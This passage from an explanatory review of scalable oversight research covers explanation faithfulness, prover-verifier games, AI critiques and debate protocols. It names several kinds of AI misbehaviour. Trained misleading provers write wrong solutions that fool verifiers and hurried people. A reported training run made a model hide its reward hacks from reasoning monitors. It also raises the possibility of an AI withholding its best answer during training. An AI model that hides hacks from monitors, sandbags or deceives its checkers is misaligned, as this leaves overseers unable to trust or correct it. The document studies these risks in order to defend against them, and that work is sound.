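- right answers that the reader rejected
- wrong answers that the reader rejected
- wrong answers that the reader accepted

Next, a reader sees the justification and judges the answers. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracy rates, (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4, so each group counts equally regardless of how many answers it contains.

If a justification is so persuasive that the reader accepts everything, the four rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.5. If the justification never changes the reader's mind, the rates are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the score is again 0.5. To score higher, a justification has to correct some of the reader's mistakes without causing as many new ones.

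Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on five sets of questions, with language models as the readers. More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly on their wrong answers. The researchers also tested one small model before and after it was trained on raters' preferences. On school arithmetic problems, they looked at wrong answers that a reader had accepted without a justification. The model's justifications led readers to the correct verdict in 72% of these cases before the training, but only 60% afterwards.

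Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent, which removed clues to the error. A better model may also have stopped making obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Their score only partly accounts for this, by treating answers that fooled the reader separately from those that did not.

It is also uncertain whether people would show the same pattern. The 19 students did worse with justifications than without by only about four judgements out of 152, which is no real evidence that justifications do harm. The justifications didn't noticeably help either, perhaps because the students already judged the answers well without them.

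### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility* (how coherent and understandable the explanation seems to people) and *utility* (whether it helps them achieve their aim). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model might approve the railway timetable because it resembles others it has seen approved, but justify the approval with a coherent argument about the gaps between trains.

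People are poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though a different model had written these afterwards. They said yes for only 57% of the reasoning traces, which the answering model had produced on the way to its answer. Even a trace may not be faithful, since a model can reach its answer by a process that the text does not describe. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right.

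An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out the justification later, and that such a justification helps if it lets someone else verify the answer. In the timetable example, the engineer can look up the gaps and check whether four minutes is enough under the safety rules. If the explanation is right about both, that part of the argument is sound however the model came up with it. Readers of a mathematical proof can likewise check it without knowing how the author discovered it.

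A faithful explanation, however, may be useless for checking an answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model. You could use it to trace exactly how the model produced its answer, but not to determine whether the answer is right.

This defence of unfaithful explanations works only if the conclusion follows from statements that the overseer can check. Suppose an AI recommends one of two signalling suppliers and gives five true reasons, but it favours that supplier for some other reason and has left out the drawbacks. An engineer who checks the five reasons won't discover this. The engineer is relying on the AI to have chosen the relevant facts fairly, so the AI's real reason for recommending the supplier matters. Faithful explanations would also help an overseer learn, over many decisions, what kinds of mistakes an AI makes, even if they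 didn't settle any single case.

### Getting people to check

An explanation can't help people catch an error unless they read it critically. *Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these designs can reduce overreliance. But Zhu and colleagues, summarising this and related work, write that such measures did not lead people to rely on AI more appropriately, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. Cognitive forcing also takes more time and effort.

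Answering first doesn't guarantee that people will read an explanation critically either. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 students solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation.

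Making the evidence easy to reach seems more promising. When Kim and colleagues offered links to web pages, 189 of their 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a link after a wrong answer ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, although the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two evidence documents one click away in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and 64% of them opened both documents every time.

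In this setting, explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. The rate was 36% without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. But explanations made people look at less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one. That did no measurable harm here, but it could have if the explanations had misrepresented the evidence.

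People may not act on gaps in the evidence even when software points them out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built software that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, then marks claims the papers do not support and points the answer left out. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text with this software and with an ordinary interface that only gave citations. The researchers trusted the AI less when they used the new software, but they did not change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the mental effort of the task.

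## Can models be trained to write reasoning that people can check?

If people have little time or energy for checking, another option is to train the AI to make its reasoning easier to check. Rewarding it for human approval does not achieve this, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment it made people accept more wrong answers. Prover-verifier games instead reward a model for convincing a weaker model, and train the weaker model to resist deception.

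### The game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced a game between two neural networks, a verifier and a more powerful prover. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it messages and earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the right answer is "no", so the verifier has to learn which messages it can rely on.

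In one example, the verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the picture, and the verifier looks there. If the picture has no blue plus sign, the prover sends the most convincing spot it can find, and the verifier still answers "no". Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

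The outcome depends on which side commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any informative message to recognise questions whose answer is "no", so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, the prover can do no better than supply the evidence the verifier's rule requires. Anil and colleagues proved that if a perfectly sound and complete rule exists, the verifier uses such a rule at every equilibrium of this second version.

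### Helpful and misleading provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to written solutions of school arithmetic problems. The prover and verifier were both models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. The prover was a single model, instructed at random either to solve the problem (the helpful role) or to write a wrong solution that looked right (the misleading role).

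Each round of training had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier, rewarding solutions that fitted the assigned role and got a high score.

The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward for each solution depended on how its score compared with the average for that problem. The table shows the rewards in the version that worked best.

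| Solution | Helpful prover | Misleading prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scores 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, scores 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Scores below average | −1 | −1 |

The misleading prover finds arguments that fool the current verifier, and the next verifier learns from them. The helpful prover then has to convince a verifier that is harder to fool. Ideally, it does this by writing steps that are clear enough for a small model to follow, and people in a hurry should find them clearer too.

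Kirchner and colleagues also proved that a perfect outcome of their game would be sound and complete. The proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and real training need not reach that outcome. Their definition of soundness covers only misleading provers of the same kind as the helpful one. To test soundness, they trained new misleading provers against the finished verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of these attacks succeeded after the first round. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, some succeeded until late in the training.

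### What happened when people checked the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and made nearly 16,000 judgements in total.

They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those the model wrote before the training.

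As the rounds of the prover-verifier game went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they did about as well as with the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. The training therefore kept solutions legible while the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than the original model's. The wrong solutions in this test were errors the helpful prover made while trying to solve the problems correctly.

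The misleading prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. Early ones were often absurd. One answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later solution, to a problem about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, contained a single error. The flatmates had 1,150 square feet to paint and a gallon covers 400, so they needed about 2.9 gallons and had to buy three. The solution gave 3.25 gallons, which meant buying four.

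In a pilot study, ten contractors judged misleading solutions fairly accurately at first, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues take both findings as signs that people find the same solutions easy or hard to check as a small model does. That is encouraging if the prover is honest. But the verifier trains on each new trick and the person does not, so the game can make the verifier harder to fool while making the misleading prover better at fooling people. An overseer who receives a tidy solution still doesn't know whether an honest or a misleading prover wrote it.

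The method also depends on how much smaller the verifier is than the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. It is unclear where a person would fall on this scale, or whether they would stay in the useful range as models improve. The training also needs problems with known answers, so using it for open questions relies on the clearer style carrying over, which is not assured.

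### Separating the solver from the translator

Training the prover to write legibly made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to get the right answer (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). One likely reason is that the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and wording that helps a small verifier may interfere with solving the problem.

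Kim and Lee gave these jobs to two models. They trained a *solver* only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrote each solution for the verifier. The translator earned reward for keeping the solver's answer and presenting it convincingly, but lost reward for making a wrong answer look especially convincing. They also gave a misleading translator the correct answer and had it argue for a different one.

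| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. Keeping the answer is the easier half of the task, since a translator could do it by copying every solution word for word. There is less evidence that the translations were easier to check. They became shorter and better structured, and the misleading translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently, and that reasoning can be locally coherent while skipping steps that only a strong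 model could fill in.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much the ordinary game lowers a prover's score. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its low score.

They call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer. The translator could supply a valid argument even if the solver had guessed or made two mistakes that cancelled out. Bastounis and colleagues' chatbot did the same when it turned a wrong factorisation into a correct Lean proof.

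If the game worked perfectly, the verifier would accept every translation of a right answer and reject every translation of a wrong one. That would be enough for someone who only needs the answer to an arithmetic problem. It would help the railway engineer choosing between two suppliers less, because a translation can make the AI's stated case clearer without showing what the AI left out.

### Rewarding what the reasoning says

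Leaving the solver's reasoning alone can also help overseers, who sometimes read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating. Training that rewards or penalises the text can make it less informative. For example, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

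Google tracked the model's reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. During the run, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so by the end, a monitor that looked only for admissions in the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them.

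Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning text caused the drop. The run was small and Google did not release the resulting model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

Kirchner and colleagues had raised a similar concern. In their experiment, the solution shown to the verifier was also the model's reasoning, and they warned that training such reasoning might encourage a model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, an overseer could use the translation to check the solver's answer and keep the untrained reasoning as evidence of what the solver did. That reasoning might still be hard to read or incomplete, but the overseer would not have trained the model to leave things out.

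### Rewriting with outside information

Rewriting an explanation after the model has finished also avoids putting pressure on its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested several ways to rewrite explanations without changing the answer and compared them on their balanced score, again with language models as readers.

Changing only the style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, more formal wording and simpler language each lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models tested, by up to 8 points out of 100, and had mixed effects elsewhere. Hedging answers in which the model had low confidence usually raised the score by less than 2 points, and hedging every answer worked at least as well. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

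Two methods did help. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares a solution with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites the explanation to mark the points where they disagree as uncertain. This raised scores on both sets of mathematics problems for all three models, by 2 to 8 points, mainly because readers recognised more wrong answers. It did not work consistently on factual questions, perhaps because comparing attempts does not show which factual claims are true.

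For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used *oracle-rephrase*. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the "oracle" and marked each claim in the explanation as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten explanation noted each problem beside the claim it affected. Scores rose by about 3 to 9 points for all three models on both sets of factual questions.

Both methods needed outside information because making a wrong explanation clearer doesn't identify the mistake, and the model may not be able to identify it either. The model's other attempts can provide that information when their mistakes differ, but not when they all contain the same mistake. A stronger model can provide it only if one exists, and the overseer then depends on that model being right. Zhu and colleagues' 19 students did not judge the rewritten explanations, so these gains have so far been shown only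 for model readers.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI can also list an explanation's faults separately, leaving the explanation unchanged. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

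People who find more flaws aren't necessarily better judges, because false complaints may lead them to reject correct answers. We therefore need to know how often a critic's complaints are correct and how people respond to the incorrect ones.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human peer reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers did not, 81.8% were correct. This suggests that AI critics can add a lot to human review, but that nearly a fifth of their additional points would mislead anyone who accepted them unchecked. Each further AI critic may add less, since two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

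People seem to like these critiques. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones. Survey approval is weak evidence of better judgement, because people in Palod and colleagues' experiment also found one-sided explanations helpful.

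A feasibility study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique also influences which issues human supervisors attend to. If the critique misses the most serious error, a supervisor who starts with the critique may be less likely to find that error than one who starts with the paper.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes an experiment that could measure both effects. Fifty students would each write and lock a review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers would count the major problems the students found, the major problems they wrongly reported, and the judgements that changed for the worse. As in the earlier studies, nobody else challenges the critic, so students have to recognise false criticisms on their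 own.

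## Why should a debate between two AIs favour the truth?

A critic that nobody challenges can mislead a person as easily as the AI it criticises. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to challenge each other. Both AIs answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

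The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in a debate. If Alice, one of the AIs, gives a false answer, her opponent Bob can win by exposing it, so he has a reason to look for the error. If Alice expects him to find it, she does better to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The AIs follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of both places. If each reply was the best available, the outcome is evidence about the lines they didn't follow. Similarly,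 a beginner at Go who can only count the final score can watch one game between two experts and learn which is probably stronger.

Unlike in a school debating contest, neither AI has to defend a position it thinks is false, and both may give the same answer. An AI can also win by refuting a single point of its opponent's without answering the others. This rule keeps debates short and makes sense when every step of an argument has to be right, but it works less well for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. For those, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

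"AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if the liar could change its claim during the game. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, which made lying harder than it would be in words.

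### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose the railway engineer has a simulation that runs for a million seconds. In each second, fixed rules determine how every train moves and every signal changes. The engineer can check one second by hand, but not a million. Alice says all the trains are on separate sections of track at the end. Bob says two are on the same section.

Alice has to state where everything is at the halfway point, second 500,000. If her final result is false, at least one half of her account must be false, because two correct halves would give a correct result. Bob has run the simulation himself, so he knows which half is wrong and disputes it. Alice then has to state the positions halfway through that half, and so on.

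| Round | Disputed seconds | Alice states the positions at | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,000,000 | 500,000 | First half |
| 2 | 0 to 500,000 | 250,000 | Second half |
| 3 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 375,000 | First half |
| 4 | 250,000 to 375,000 | 312,500 | Second half |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 371,203 to 371,205 | 371,204 | Second half |

After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single second. In Alice's account, train 12 is waiting at a red signal at second 371,204 and is past it at second 371,205. The engineer looks up the rule, sees that a train can't pass a red signal, and decides in Bob's favour.

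Alice could have given different positions along the way, but that would only have moved the false step. If her result had been true, she could have given the true positions every time, and the last step would have been correct whichever half Bob disputed. Each extra round doubles the length of computation that a debate can handle, so a billion steps would need only 30 rounds.

This version works only if the rules involve no randomness. If trains broke down at random, Alice and Bob could both run the simulation honestly and still get different results.

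### How hard a question can a debate settle?

Irving and colleagues studied the power of debate by replacing the person with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time* and giving the two AIs unlimited computing power. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a manageable computation.

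Such a judge might check alone whether a particular timetable obeys a list of rules. If Alice may propose a timetable, the judge can settle whether a timetable that obeys the rules exists, by checking hers. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle whether some timetable works whatever delay occurs, because Bob will look for a delay that breaks Alice's proposal. Each further turn lets the judge settle questions with one more "there is" or "for every".

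If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulations far too long for anyone to run. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since no real AI could solve all such problems. It suggests that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle.

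Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. His proof rewrites the computation as polynomials, which requires knowing how each step works inside. Nobody can write out a person's judgement in this way, so the theory treats the person as a black box, the human-judgement oracle. Shamir's theorem fails once a computation can consult an arbitrary black box, which is why it doesn't make a second AI unnecessary.

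The debate theorem still holds with a black box because the debaters never need to know how the box works. They narrow their disagreement to one step, and if that step is a question for a person, the judge asks the person. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among 1,000 is odd or even. A verifier with one prover has to repeat nearly all the questions, but in a debate Bob points out the false answer and the judge repeats only that question.

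### Keeping the honest side's work manageable

Real AIs have limited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more than a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols that avoid this problem. In the simplest, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of the computation, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgement. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

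The honest AI has to do only slightly more work than the computation requires, even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power. The human judge answers the same number of questions however long the computation is. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest AI and the judge.

People don't all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts how likely a person is to say "yes". Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with Alice's figure.

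In this version the right side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of judgements depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to the human answers. If a small change in the probability of each answer can change the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* times as much, the number of judgements grows with *K*². For a million-step computation, debate no longer reduces the number of judgements once *K* reaches about 1,000.

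The number of judgements is fixed, but it can still be large. With the constants in the written protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million answers even if *K* were 1. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead count the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has a million simple operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation Bob named, one for Alice's result and two for the inputs.

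No protocol can do much better on a question whose answer depends on all of its *n* bits. A judge who reads *k* bits can reach at most 2*ᵏ* different places, so *k* must be at least the base-2 logarithm of *n*. The result assumes that the AIs have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads every bit correctly. Misreading one of the first 20 bits would send the judge to the wrong operation.

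In all this work, people judge debates mainly to train the AIs. Irving and colleagues propose that an AI, once trained, answers without a debate. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob still looks for errors after training, but no person judges, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. An overseer who relies on such a system trusts that the training worked and doesn't check the particular answer.

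### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. But an AI may reach its answer by shortcuts that no person can judge directly. If a problem takes 1,000 such shortcuts to solve, and each takes 1,000 steps to spell out, the full argument has a million steps, which may be more than the AI can produce.

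Having Alice spell out only what Bob disputes saves work, but it fails when Bob doesn't know which step to dispute. Suppose Alice lists 1,000 shortcuts and Bob picks one. She spells it out in 1,000 small steps, and he picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that Alice can list 1,000 shortcuts, one of them false, without either AI knowing which one. Bob would then have to check them all.

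Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that such arguments had arisen in debates between people. They illustrated them with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't find the factors, and no published method could find them in a reasonable time.

A liar who says that the number is prime can argue that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but neither debater knows which. If they keep halving the range, the honest debater has to guess the right half about a thousand times in a row. Bob could compare Alice's positions with his own in the railway simulation, but here he has nothing to compare her claims with.

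Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. They were more worried about physics, where they could apparently construct a dishonest argument for every question they had been studying that they couldn't tell from an honest one. To build one, the liar picks a claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, has about an even chance of being true anyway, and would help prove the false answer. The liar assumes this claim and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

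A judge who checks a single step will always find it correct if the argument is honest, and almost always if it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, each of which already had about 30 parts. Among the parts a judge would assess, the widest disagreement was between almost 100% confidence and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable expectation. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal any flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

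*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob set Alice similar problems that he has constructed so that he knows the answer. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask her for a factor of the product. If she couldn't find one, her failure to factor RSA-2048 would be only weak evidence that it has no factors. This test works only for some kinds of problem.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

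Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. In their protocol:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
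4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right, and loses points if she is wrong. In the last round, the protocol measures Bob's error against the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it uses the probability implied by Bob's own probabilities for the sub-claims.

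Suppose Alice's argument has 100 sub-claims and one is false, but neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 99% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other. Her average gain is zero, so she can't expect to gain from an error she can't find herself.

Now suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities. An honest Alice gains only 0.01 points in every debate, so it would take very many debates for the difference to affect training. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments whose conclusions hold despite small doubts about the sub-claims.

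Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. This must hold however the errors are related. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed the error.)

Suppose Alice argues that a braking system is reliable because most of 99 published studies support it. The table shows how *ρ* varies with the number of studies she relies on.

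| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error if her conclusion is false | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 studies support the system, and a majority is enough | 17 | At least 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 studies support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | At least 2% | 50 |
| All 99 studies support it, and all have to be right | 1 | At least 1% | 99 |

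An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim in it. An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting even if her argument is unstable. The protocol can therefore reject true answers that have only unstable arguments, but it doesn't accept false ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, but a protocol that rejected true answers to most questions would be no help to an overseer.

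A mathematical proof is a typical unstable argument, since one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate the sub-claims that depend on uncertain evidence. In the railway case, Lean would check the proof that the trains can't meet if the braking distances are right, and the AIs would debate the evidence about braking.

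The amount of computing Bob may need is a serious limitation. The bound on it grows as 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, so Alice has to use only a few at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

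### Checking how sensitive an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice says which of her sub-claims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using weights calculated from the form of the argument, and they debate it next.

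If Alice says 66 of the 99 studies support the braking system, Bob picks one of the 66. If most of the 99 don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 don't either, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If she says only 50 support it, he objects that a single error would overturn her argument.

The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of sub-claims. When *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. A person may have to answer a question at the end of each debate, but 190 questions are far fewer than the nearly one million sub-claims that the complete argument could have at its lowest level. With *ρ* at 50, the same confidence would take about 375,000 debates.

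Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee. Their protocol works for every question that has a stable argument, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. They prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer queries. A protocol that did so would have to rely on some regularity in how people judge.

In this protocol, an honest Bob no longer needs to be good at finding errors, because he checks how sensitive the argument is and then picks at random, much like the verifier in Chen and colleagues' method for robust calculations with one prover. An opponent is most valuable when it can go straight to the error, as in the railway simulation, and seems to add little to a well-designed random check when neither AI knows where the error is.

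### What the proofs assume

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AIs with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. How equal they must be depends on the protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can beat a much more powerful liar, as long as it can carry out the computation. In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs more computing power than Alice. Developers can make the debaters roughly equal by using two copies of one model, but the copies will share blind spots. If neither knows that wet leaves double a train's braking distance, Bob won't object to a timetable that doesn't allow for it.

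The theorems rely on one side arguing for the truth because that is how it wins, so they don't require an AI that values honesty. That incentive fails if an AI wants something more than it wants to win. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists one such case among its open problems, in which an AI might withhold its best answer during training so that the training can't reinforce it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that even when the truth wins, a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debaters convey to the judge.

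The theorems also assume that the debaters play well, which training may not achieve. Irving and colleagues worry that AIs might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that lies. Prover-estimator debate makes training harder still, because Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so hers has to be fixed before he responds. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

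For a fallible overseer, the most important assumption is that the human-judgement oracle is right by definition. Suppose the engineer would misjudge one in 1,000 of the steps in the million-second simulation. If Alice can predict which, she has about 1,000 places to put a false step that the engineer will approve. Bob will then lose even if he leads the debate to that exact step. Asking several engineers helps if their errors are random, but not if they all make the same mistake.

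Irving separates the question of whether human judgement would lead to a safe result if people could judge every step, allowing for small errors, from the question of whether training by debate leads to such a result. The theorems about debate address only the second question, and systematic human bias can make the answer to the first "no". UK AISI calls systematic human error a major problem for the correctness of debate outputs and asks researchers for protocols in which a debater could block questions that exploit such errors.

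For some questions, it isn't clear what the oracle should answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AIs that research whether the next AI is safe to release. These AIs might have to decide how much an experiment on a model deliberately given a flaw reveals about the new AI. Experts can disagree about this even when they have all the facts. Bowkis and colleagues note that protocols such as debate assume one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. Splitting up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

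Doubly-efficient debate can allow for disagreement among people by having Alice predict what share of them would agree. But a debate showing that 75% of engineers would accept a piece of evidence doesn't show that they would be right to accept it.

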